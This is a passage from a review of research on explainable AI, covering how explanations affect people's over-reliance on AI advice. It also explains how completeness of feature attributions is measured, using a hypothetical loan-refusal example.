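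People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the forcing designs. On the whole task, only they made significantly more correct decisions when the AI was wrong. Participants also tended to do better on the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted less, so a company that chooses its design by customer preference may pick one that leaves people worse at handling those mistakes.

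In one of the forcing designs, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. This is almost identical to the standard way of measuring reliance, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a similar procedure. If answering first makes people more careful, those studies may underestimate how much people over-rely on an AI when they see its recommendation from the start.

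### Can the reader verify the answer?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. An explanation can describe the model accurately and still give people no way to do this. The refused applicant's SHAP values were accurate, but they gave the officer no way to find out about her $60,000 at another bank.

This overlaps with the effort account but is distinct from it. Written maze directions let people verify the answer, since anyone who traces them will eventually reach the wall. But the directions did not reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation, presumably because tracing them was tedious. The SHAP chart takes only a few seconds to read, but studying it for longer will not show that the refusal was wrong. To reduce over-reliance, an explanation probably has to be both easy to check and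 able to expose a mistake.

Giving people evidence they can check may be more useful than giving them an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. These are correlations, so people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to use the evidence.

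### Where the accounts predict different results

All four accounts can explain why a loan officer accepts a bad refusal that comes with a tidy reason, but they differ on what would happen if the bank changed something.

| Change | Predictions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Add an explanation that is no practical help | If explanations work as a sign of competence, people accept more wrong advice. The other accounts predict little change. | Written maze directions made no difference compared with the suggestion alone. |
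| Pay more for right answers | The effort account predicts less over-reliance. If people rely on a fixed impression of competence, payment should matter little. | Over-reliance fell in the mazes. |
| Make errors obvious, without forcing anyone to think | The effort and verifiability accounts predict less over-reliance. If people engage only when made to, little should change. | Over-reliance fell to zero with the blue path, among 15 people. |
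| Make people pause, with the same explanation | Buçinca and colleagues predict less over-reliance. If verifiability were all that mattered, a pause should change nothing. | Over-reliance on the choice of ingredient fell from 64% to 48%. |

The first row counts against the sign-of-competence account, but not decisively. Vasconcelos and colleagues removed features known to affect trust. For example, they called the AI's answers "suggestions" and did not say how accurate the AI was. Participants had also practised with the AI and seen some of its mistakes. An empty explanation may have more influence on someone using a polished product for the first time.

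The last row is evidence that being able to verify an answer is not enough to prevent over-reliance. The display in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment listed the ingredients the AI recognised. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed that the main source of carbohydrates was missing from the list, yet most people who saw the explanation from the start accepted the wrong choice. This result is also compatible with the effort account. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making it harder to accept advice without thinking. If so, the two accounts describe the same thing in different ways.

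### When good explanations support bad advice

Reading an explanation carefully can also lead to over-reliance, because the explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for cases in which a plausible explanation persuades someone to follow incorrect advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic.

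The clearest evidence comes from *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), which asked 136 people to identify birds in 12 photographs and used a short test to divide them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Participants named the species, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and answered again. The explanation was either a written description of the bird or three photographs of similar birds. Half of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and the explanations were "incorrect" for half of the right suggestions and half of the wrong ones.

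Spitzer and colleagues call an explanation correct if it fits the species the AI named. "Fitting" is a clearer word for this, because "correct" has so far meant true to the model. If the AI mistakes one warbler for another and shows three photographs of the species it wrongly named, the explanation still counts as correct under their definition.

Explanations that fit the AI's suggestion made people more likely to switch to it when it was right, and less likely to keep their own right answer when it was wrong. The second effect was largest among experts who saw photographs. When the AI suggested the wrong bird, these experts kept 57% of their right answers if the photographs did not fit the suggestion, but only 29% if they saw three that did. Written descriptions did not have this effect on experts.

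One of these effects raises accuracy and the other lowers it, and the researchers found no significant effect of fitting explanations on overall accuracy. As with Ben and Carla, accuracy alone would not have shown these effects.

The gap between 57% and 29% probably overstates how persuasive the photographs that fit the AI's suggestion were. Some of the photographs that did not fit showed the bird's true species. In one case the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs were of Tennessee warblers. An expert who had already identified the bird correctly had good reason to keep that answer after seeing them. The results are also weak evidence about whether non-experts abandon right answers, because non-experts identified only about 6% to 8% of the birds before seeing any advice. Together they had perhaps two dozen right answers to abandon.

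Morrison and colleagues (2024) had already reported that explanations that do not fit the AI's prediction can lead to inappropriate reliance, especially among non-experts. The two papers share several authors, both use bird identification, and they may use some of the same data, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

In the bird study, what the photographs showed made a large difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an explanation persuades people merely by being there. The experts seem to have been misled because they paid attention to the photographs. This suggests a risk in cognitive forcing: making people study an explanation that fits wrong advice could strengthen their belief in that advice, unless they can also check the answer independently.

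### When bad explanations spoil good advice

Explanations can also cause under-reliance. In the bird study, non-experts who saw photographs switched to correct suggestions 26 percentage points less often when the photographs did not fit. With written descriptions, the gap was 3 points. A mismatched photograph is easy to notice, but a non-expert may not know that a description is wrong when it gives a particular warbler a grey head.

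Cabitza and colleagues discuss the white-box paradox, but their experiment tested this opposite case. They gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles, with answers and explanations from a simulated version of ChatGPT. Thirteen of the answers were right, and six of those came with misleading explanations. In one puzzle, the AI correctly picked "flowers" as the word that did not belong, but said the other words were colours when they were all names of flowers.

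The students did significantly worse on puzzles where a right answer came with a misleading explanation than on those where it came with a good one. They were not significantly less confident in their answers, so they may not have noticed anything wrong. Cabitza and colleagues think the explanations distracted students from checking the answer, which is often easy in a logic puzzle. But the good and misleading explanations came with different puzzles, so a difference in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

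A reader who already agrees with the answer may be less likely to notice a bad explanation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. A loan officer who had already decided, correctly, to approve a loan might therefore overlook a nonsensical reason for approving it and go on trusting the model despite this clear sign of a fault.

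## Do explanations make people accept more wrong advice?

An explanation can lead someone to accept wrong advice in several ways, but single experiments cannot show how common this is. The largest recent summary of the evidence addresses whether explanations help people answer correctly more often, which is a slightly different question.

### The average effect on accuracy

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. Some people had AI advice with an explanation (a feature attribution, a counterfactual or a set of similar examples), while others had the advice alone or no help. Haag expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants vary, to put results from easy and hard tasks on one scale.

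| Comparison | People | Average gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation, against no help | about 4,600 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with an explanation, against advice alone | about 7,700 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

These numbers are easier to judge in percentage points. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment on used-car prices, the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 11.5 points. With that standard deviation, advice with an explanation would raise accuracy by about six points compared with no help, but only about one of those points would come from the explanation.

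The true gain may be even smaller than one point. Haag checked each study for problems that can distort results, such as unclear assignment to groups or the exclusion of many participants, and rated 17 studies as having a low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns and 4 as high-risk. The gain over advice alone was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in the middle group and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. In the comparison with no help, however, the low-risk studies found the larger gain (0.62 against 0.37), though that difference could be due to chance.

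The type of explanation made no significant difference. The gain over advice alone was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. People misread counterfactuals least in Xuan and colleagues' experiment, so an explanation that causes fewer misunderstandings does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

An average near zero could mean that explanations do very little, or that they make a loan officer like Ben behave like Carla, who accepts more right advice and more wrong advice. Only experiments that report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately can show which is happening.

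### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied whether explanations help a person and an AI decide better together than either would alone, in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* They found that explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, according to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Much of the later research is about whether this holds for other tasks and for explanations by language models.

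The table covers three studies and compares advice alone with advice that came with written reasons. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people were given factual questions with two possible answers, along with a language model's answer. In *AI Knows Best* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build.

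| Experiment | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Used-car prices (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62% |
| Fact-checking (Warren and colleagues) | 73% → 76% | 36% → 40% |
| Tutors' praise (Chen and colleagues) | rose | 71% → 77% |

(The tutoring figures are averages over two groups of participants, weighted by size.)

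Acceptance of wrong advice rose in all four experiments, by two to seven points. The increase was statistically significant in the tutoring experiment, but could be due to chance in the used-car and fact-checking experiments. Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased agreement with the model overall, and concluded that this included wrong answers. The results suggest that written reasons usually cause a small increase in over-reliance. Written reasons also make people accept more right advice.

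Kim and colleagues had participants answer factual questions with help from "Theta", which they described as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. They did not tell participants that Theta would be wrong half the time. Its explanations were short paragraphs of facts supporting its answer, not necessarily descriptions of how the model had reached it. With an explanation, participants' accuracy rose from 67% to 78% when Theta was right and fell from 22% to 17% when it was wrong. Averaging the two gives a rise from 44.5% to 47.7%, so people did slightly better overall while accepting more mistakes.

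The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the participants in a pilot study had each answered correctly. Many of Theta's wrong answers were what people already believed, which explains why participants who saw no explanation agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This choice of questions also left little room for over-reliance to rise, so the five-point increase may not apply to questions people know more about.

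In the tutoring experiment, each participant used five versions of the interface and judged 20 examples of praise with each. One version had no AI. Another showed only the AI's label, "correct" or "incorrect", and the other three added written reasoning, highlighting of the relevant words, or both. The AI was right 80% of the time.

| Version | Wrong answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| No AI | 53% |
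| Label only | 71% |
| Label and highlighting | 72% |
| Label and written reasoning | 77% |
| Label and both | 78% |

Without AI, people were wrong 53% of the time. Seeing the label alone raised that rate by 18 percentage points, and adding the written reasoning raised it by about 7 more, so the advice itself increased errors more than its explanation did. Highlighting made no significant difference, perhaps because it only directed people to words they could judge for themselves.

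Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, since the written reasoning also made people reject correct advice less often. People spent about six or seven seconds on each example with the label alone and ten to thirteen with an explanation, so they probably read the reasoning, and they seem to have found it convincing.

### Higher accuracy without better judgement

The used-car experiment shows that an interface can improve people's results without helping them spot mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports the experiment, which involved 240 people who had bought or looked for used cars. Each saw 16 German listings, with photographs, specifications and the asking price, and judged whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had set the correct answers. The AI, a version of GPT-5.1, judged 75% of the listings correctly.

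The simplest version of the interface showed only the AI's overall verdict. The most detailed version also showed the verdicts the AI reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, with written reasons for all three.

| | Plainest | Richest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% | +9.6 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% | −8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% | +5.1 |

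There were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected wrong advice gave the right answer. Accuracy therefore depends on three numbers: how often the advice is right (*p*), how often people follow right advice, and how often they reject wrong advice.

accuracy = *p* × right advice followed + (1 − *p*) × wrong advice rejected

With *p* at 0.75, the plainest version gives 0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8, or 61.8%. The richest gives 0.75 × 77.4 + 0.25 × 35.4, or 66.9%. With the richest version, people gained 9.6 points on three-quarters of the listings and lost 8.4 points on the other quarter.

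With the richest version, people mostly just agreed with the AI more and were hardly better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed 77.4% of right advice and 64.6% of wrong advice, a gap of 12.8 points. With the plainest version, they followed 67.8% of right advice and 56.2% of wrong advice, a gap of 11.6 points.

The same shift in behaviour would do harm if the AI's advice were right less than about 47% of the time. At that value of *p*, the gain, 9.6 × *p*, equals the loss, 8.4 × (1 − *p*). If the advice were right 40% of the time, accuracy would fall from 53.4% to 52.2%. A bank is unlikely to use a model that is wrong more often than not, but a model that is accurate on average can be that bad for one group of applicants, such as those who keep their savings at another bank. An interface that improves decisions overall could make them worse for that group, and the overall figures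 would not show it.

The 47% is a rough estimate, because each version of the interface produced only about 240 decisions on wrong advice. Differences among the four versions in how people handled advice were statistically significant when the advice was right, but not when it was wrong. The calculation also assumes that people would respond the same way to a worse AI. They might not, especially if they found out how often it had been wrong. The participants in this study never found out.

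Explanations caused only part of the shift. On their own, they raised how often participants followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They also lowered how often participants rejected wrong advice from 40.0% to 37.7%, but that drop was not significant. If we use these figures anyway, the break-even point is about 33%. The separate verdicts had a clearer effect on mistakes. When the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing them cut how often participants rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, though the researchers had chosen listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made no difference.

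Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every verdict without reading anything, well above what any of the four groups scored. Complete over-reliance would therefore have given the best accuracy in this experiment, but nobody would have caught the AI's mistakes, and catching them is usually the reason for having a person in the process.

### A result that changed on revision

In its first version, *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made the stronger claim that, on visual puzzles, a language model's explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. The revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, no longer supports that claim.

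In this experiment, 100 science and technology students each solved ten puzzles. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, which participants chose from eight options. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. One group of 20 saw the AI's answer with a written explanation, and another saw it with the probability the AI gave each option. Of the other three groups, one had a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the AI, one saw only the AI's answer, and one had no AI.

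The group with written explanations corrected 13 of the AI's 80 mistakes (16%), while the group with probabilities corrected 30 of 80 (37.5%). The paper's first version reported the differences in error correction as highly significant (p < .001). In the revision, the differences narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance (p = .055), and Cohen and colleagues describe the advantage of probabilities as only a pattern in their sample.

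The original test wrongly compared six sets of results, although participants formed only five groups. The sixth set came from a policy the researchers worked out afterwards, which used the AI's answer when one option was clearly the most probable and otherwise used the answer of a participant in the probability group. The first version also gave the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, which suggests a copying mistake.

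A p-value of .055 does not show that the two displays are equally good, and with 20 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The 16% and 37.5% compare explanations with probabilities, so they cannot show whether explanations made people correct fewer mistakes than they would have with the answer alone. The other 84% of wrong answers in the explanation group also cannot be counted as accepted. Unlike the car buyers, someone who rejected the AI's answer still had seven options to choose from, and people with no AI solved only about a quarter of the puzzles.

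A smaller experiment in the same paper measured the effect of explanations more directly. Twenty-seven master's students answered each puzzle, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation.

| | Before any advice | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
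| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Participants became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. On puzzles where the AI was wrong, they were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. This is evidence that explanations can reassure people without changing what they do. But participants had already settled on an answer before they saw the explanation, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

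### Cases where explanations helped

Cohen and colleagues repeated the comparison with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and got very different results. Another 80 students each answered ten questions, and the AI again answered six correctly. Some students saw an explanation by a language model, some saw one by LSAT experts, and others saw probabilities or the answer alone.

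| Help given | Right advice followed | AI's mistakes corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the language model's explanations, people followed more right advice and corrected more mistakes, as explanations are meant to help them do. Unlike the improvement in the used-car experiment, this one cannot be explained by greater agreement with the AI. These participants did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time.

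The groups were small too. The 47.5% and 27.5% are 38 and 22 corrected mistakes, out of 80 in each group. The paper again gave one test statistic for both accuracy and error correction, so the 24-point improvement in accuracy is the safer finding. The study also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the explanations taught people how to solve the questions or stopped the bare answers from misleading them.

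Readers can check the reasoning in an LSAT explanation against the short argument in the question, since both are in words. In the visual puzzles, they had to translate sentences about shapes back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is one reason the results differed, but the two experiments also used different models and explanations of different quality. Probabilities may have done badly on the LSAT because the model often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

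The first version also claimed that trust and perceived clarity are poor guides to how well people perform, but its own results are less clear. In both tasks, the display that participants rated highest for trust and clarity also had the highest accuracy. The confidence of the 27 master's students is better evidence for the claim.

Kim and colleagues found two other things that reduced over-reliance. The first was links to sources. When Theta gave an answer with three links and no explanation, people agreed with 68% of its wrong answers, compared with 78% when it gave only an answer. They also agreed with more of its right answers, 73% against 67%. Adding an explanation to the links brought agreement with wrong answers back up to 77%.

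| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67% | 78% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 52.6% |
| All three | 80% | 77% | 51.5% |

(The accuracy figures are averages over right and wrong answers, which were equally common.)

Participants clicked on a linked source only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, though people who click may be more careful anyway. The researchers had checked that the links were real and relevant. Invented or irrelevant links might have the opposite effect if people take links as a sign of quality.

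People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One response said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of roughly 430 million, which is about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradiction like this, compared with 83% of those with a consistent explanation. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers did not add or remove them, so those three questions may just have been easier to get right.

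### When the evidence is one click away

Warren and colleagues made checking much easier. Participants saw a claim, the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open on the same screen. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons why the AI was more or less certain. For each of eight claims, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

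People followed 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts when they saw no explanation, 40% when they saw reasons for the verdict and 32% when they saw reasons for the uncertainty. The differences were not statistically significant. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to over-reliance when people have the evidence. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the four-point rise with reasons for the verdict is close to the five-point rise in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and the study may have been too small to detect an effect of that size.

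Over-reliance was also less common than in most of the other experiments, perhaps partly because of the answer options. Participants who doubted a verdict could ask for more research instead of saying that the AI was wrong, as real fact-checkers can. The car buyers did not have that option.

Explanations did change how people used the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with only 55% to 57% with one. Some people apparently treated the explanation as a summary and saw no need to read further. This did no measurable harm here, but it could do harm where the explanation leaves out or distorts what the documents contain. Other participants used the explanation and the documents together, and one wrote that "sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

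### Persuasive reasons in a real competition

Most of these experiments used questions that nobody needed answered. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on real entries to a competition run by MIT Solve, which looks for solutions to social problems. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the 228 evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, and the 48 entries came from a 2024 challenge on global health equity. Evaluators worked without AI, with an AI recommendation alone, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

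Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, particularly when it recommended rejecting an entry. Evaluators who also saw a written rationale complied more than those who saw only the recommendation, but their decisions were no better. More persuasive rationales produced more agreement.

In the 2025 version, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. It also reports that the rationales led people to reject substantially more entries that an independent expert panel thought should have gone forward. In both versions, adding rationales to the recommendations increased compliance but not decision quality.

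Wrongful rejections are particularly hard to notice because a bank usually never learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid, whereas it finds out within a few years if a borrower cannot repay. An explanation that mainly makes people accept recommendations to refuse could therefore do harm for a long time without anyone at the bank noticing.

Another recent experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), found that explanations increased average reliance on the AI without meaningfully improving accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent. This suggests that persuasive explanations can do the most harm to people who would have done better than the AI on their own, by leading them to agree with it.

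### What separates the cases

The studies differ most clearly in whether readers could check the answer. Explanations reduced mistakes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' large mazes, where a wrong path visibly crossed a wall, and in the LSAT questions, where readers could compare the explanation with the argument. They did not help people catch mistakes in the used-car experiment, where they described how the AI had judged the car but added no evidence about it. Readers of the factual explanations could not check most of the facts without clicking a link.

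Being able to check an explanation is not enough. The LSAT experts' explanations also discussed arguments that readers had in front of them, but accuracy was 17 points lower with the experts' explanations than with the language model's. Participants rated the experts' as less clear, so they may have been harder to use. Haag similarly argues that what matters is how well an explanation fits the task, which could be why no single type of explanation did best in the meta-analysis.

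Expertise has a less consistent effect. In the tutoring experiment, the 47 participants who were trained tutors accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes than the other 48. But they also rejected more of its correct advice and were slightly less accurate overall (71% against 75%). The two groups did about equally well without AI, so the tutors' training had not made them noticeably better at this task. It may only have made them more confident in their own opinion. Among the car buyers, people who knew more about cars rejected more of the AI's mistakes. In Spitzer and colleagues' bird study, however, fitting photographs misled experts the most.

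DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and lay people judged medical images. It suggests that adding an explanation to an AI's recommendation can sometimes do more harm than good, so medical training may not remove the risk.

The form of an explanation affects how much wrong advice people accept, although the evidence comes mostly from single studies. When an AI judged tutors' praise, written reasoning increased over-reliance on its judgements, but highlighting did not. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a pilot study, people followed 62.0% of wrong advice without an explanation, 62.5% with an explanation of the input features, and 70.9% when the explanation predicted the outcome of each option. A loan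 officer might likewise find "this loan will lose us $4,000" harder to dismiss than a chart of the factors behind the score, even if the same faulty model produced both.

There is least evidence about how stakes affect over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less over-reliance in the mazes when they paid more for right answers, but the newer experiments did not vary the reward. Cohen and colleagues paid their students the same amount for each right answer in both tasks, so a difference in pay cannot explain why explanations helped with the LSAT but not with the puzzles. The MIT Solve evaluators were judging real entries, and the written rationales still made them more likely to comply with the AI.

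## How is completeness measured, and what can a high score miss?

In several experiments, explanations made people accept more of an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Developers could try to prevent some of this harm by testing explanations before anyone relies on them. Completeness is an obvious quality to test, both because many misreadings begin with something the explanation left out and because a computer can measure completeness without human participants.

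### Three meanings of the word

Nauta and colleagues distinguish two kinds of completeness. The first, reasoning-completeness, is how much of the model's internal workings an explanation describes. A short points table is fully complete in this sense, while a surrogate tree that only copies the model's outputs is at the other extreme. Researchers seldom quantify reasoning-completeness.

Output-completeness is how much of the model's output the explanation accounts for. If a bank explains a refusal by naming two features, and those two would have led to the refusal by themselves, the explanation is output-complete even though it leaves out how the model combines them. Most numerical tests measure this kind of completeness.

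In research on feature attribution, completeness is also the name of a rule. The contributions must add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for a reference case, called the baseline. Integrated Gradients obeys the rule. This method, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts from a baseline such as a black image and changes it in a straight line into the real input. Along the way, it measures how strongly the output responds to each feature:

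contribution of feature *i* = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α goes from 0 to 1 as the baseline turns into the input. The integral is the average response to the feature along the way. Multiplying it by the distance the feature moved gives the contribution, and the contributions of all the features satisfy the rule:

sum of contributions = F(x) − F(x′)

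The rule can expose a bad explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model with one feature, whose output is 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, steeply at first and then levelling off to a slope of only 0.034. An explanation based on that final slope would suggest that the feature hardly matters, but its 0.034 would fall far short of the 0.993 it should account for. Integrated Gradients gives the full 0.993. A credit model's output might level off in the same way if the first few missed payments ruin the score and one more makes little difference.

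However, Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy the rule by design, so they pass this check on any model. Sarpong and Commey call the check trivial for such methods. A perfect score from one of them is no evidence that the explanation is good.

### One refusal, two scores

Suppose a bank's model gives a typical customer a score of 1.9 and approves any score above zero. For each applicant, it adds or subtracts something for six facts. One applicant's contributions are −1.2 for debt, −0.9 for missed payments, +0.5 for income, −0.3 for the age of her account, −0.2 for her postcode and +0.1 for employment. They total −2.0, so her score is −0.1 and the bank refuses her. (All these figures are invented.)

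The full list obeys the rule, but the bank wants to show her a shorter one. There are two natural ways to measure how much of the result a shorter list covers:

share of the total = sum of the contributions shown ÷ sum of all contributions

share of absolute contributions = sum of the sizes shown ÷ sum of all sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs

Debt and missed payments together contribute −2.1, which is 105% of the total of −2.0. The absolute values of all six contributions add up to 3.2, and those two make up only 66% of that.

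| Features shown | Feature added | Share of the total | Share of absolute contributions | Score from these features alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt (−1.2) | 60% | 38% | 0.7 (approve) |
| 2 | Missed payments (−0.9) | 105% | 66% | −0.2 (refuse) |
| 3 | Income (+0.5) | 80% | 81% | 0.3 (approve) |
| 4 | Account age (−0.3) | 95% | 91% | 0.0 (refuse) |
| 5 | Postcode (−0.2) | 105% | 97% | −0.2 (refuse) |
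| 6 | Employment (+0.1) | 100% | 100% | −0.1 (refuse) |

The share of the total can rise or fall as the list grows, because her income cancels part of what counted against her. A list of two features accounts for more than 100% of the total while omitting a third of everything that moved her score, and adding a true and useful third fact lowers the share to 80%. The share of absolute contributions can only rise as the list grows, so it is the better guide to how much a list leaves out.

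Postcode counts for little in both measures. It is among the first features the bank drops when it shortens the list, and the four that remain still score 95% and 91%. Yet postcode may matter most. In a segregated city it can be a proxy for race, so a regulator would want to know that the model uses it at all. It was also enough to decide this case, since without the −0.2 her score would have been +0.1 and the bank would have approved her.

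The order of the list matters too. If the bank listed only the facts that counted against her, the list would account for 130% of the total, and postcode would come fourth and might appear in the letter.

### Keeping features, deleting them, and comparing outputs

Most models don't add up their inputs so neatly, so researchers test completeness by changing the input and seeing what happens to the output. Nauta and colleagues describe several such tests. The preservation check keeps the features in the explanation and replaces all the others, for example with a typical customer's values. If the decision survives, the explanation contained enough to produce it. The deletion check replaces the features in the explanation and keeps the others, and this time the decision should change. If S is the set of features in the explanation, the two results are:

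loss from keeping only S = f(x) − f(x with only S)

change from deleting S = f(x) − f(x without S)

A good explanation has a small loss and a large change. In research on language, these measures are often called "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness". Researchers also apply versions of them to circuits, the groups of components inside a language model that carry out a particular task.

The last column of the table shows the preservation check for the refused applicant. A list of her debt and missed payments passes, because a typical customer with the same debt and missed payments would also be refused. Adding her income makes the list fail, even though the longer list is accurate and contains more information.

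Debt and missed payments also pass the deletion check, since replacing them raises her score to 2.0. But postcode passes by itself, and so does account age. Her score is so close to the cut-off that replacing any one of four of the six features would reverse the decision. Passing the deletion check therefore shows that the listed features affected the decision, but the unlisted ones may have affected it too. Nauta and colleagues recommend comparing the result with random deletions, which would show how easy the check was to pass in her case.

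For a surrogate model, the usual test is fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the real model:

fidelity = cases where the surrogate and the model agree ÷ all cases

Some researchers compare the accuracy of the two models instead, but this can mislead because the models may be wrong about different people. If each is right about 90 of 100 applicants, they could still disagree on 20. Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. Nauta and colleagues stress that fidelity does not measure correctness, although some papers present it as if it did.

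### Deleting a feature means replacing it

A model usually needs a value for every input, so the tester has to replace a deleted feature with something. Zero can be a bad choice because it has its own meaning, as when zero missed payments means a perfect record. A typical value can also be a bad choice if it conflicts with the other inputs. If an applicant has missed twelve monthly payments and the tester changes the age of her account to two months, the inputs describe a customer who could not exist. The training data would have included no one like her, so the model's score may be meaningless.

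Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a model's score can drop for two reasons when a tester blanks out the pixels an explanation marks as important. The explanation may have found the right pixels, or the altered image may be unlike those the model was trained on.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of replacement for removed pixels affects incremental deletion. This test removes pixels group by group, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records how fast the model's output falls. Nauta and colleagues classify it mainly as a test of correctness, but the point where all the important features are gone also gives a measure of output-completeness. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, replacing pixels with zeros, averages, noise or shuffled parts of the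 image. The methods' ranking changed greatly with the replacement.

They also proved that the problem exists for a linear model, which only multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the tester replaces features with zero, the best explanations score each feature by its weight times its value. If the tester adds random noise to the features, the best explanations score each feature by its weight alone. A feature with a small weight but a large value could therefore rank near the top in the first test and near the bottom in the second, with no change to the model.

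Insertion works in reverse, starting from a blank or blurred image and adding the most important pixels first. It ranked the methods more consistently, but 80% of its score came from highly unnatural images. The ranking may only reflect how quickly each method gets the model back to a recognisable picture. Picard and colleagues found that no existing pixel replacement they tried both removed the information and kept the images realistic. Their new replacement, generated from the model itself, improves the trade-off.

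Another solution is to retrain the model. A test called ROAR removes from all the data the features that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left, and checks whether accuracy falls further than it does after random removal. The new model is trained on altered inputs, so they no longer differ from its training data. But as Nauta and colleagues point out, ROAR doesn't test the model that customers face. It also requires another round of training for every measurement.

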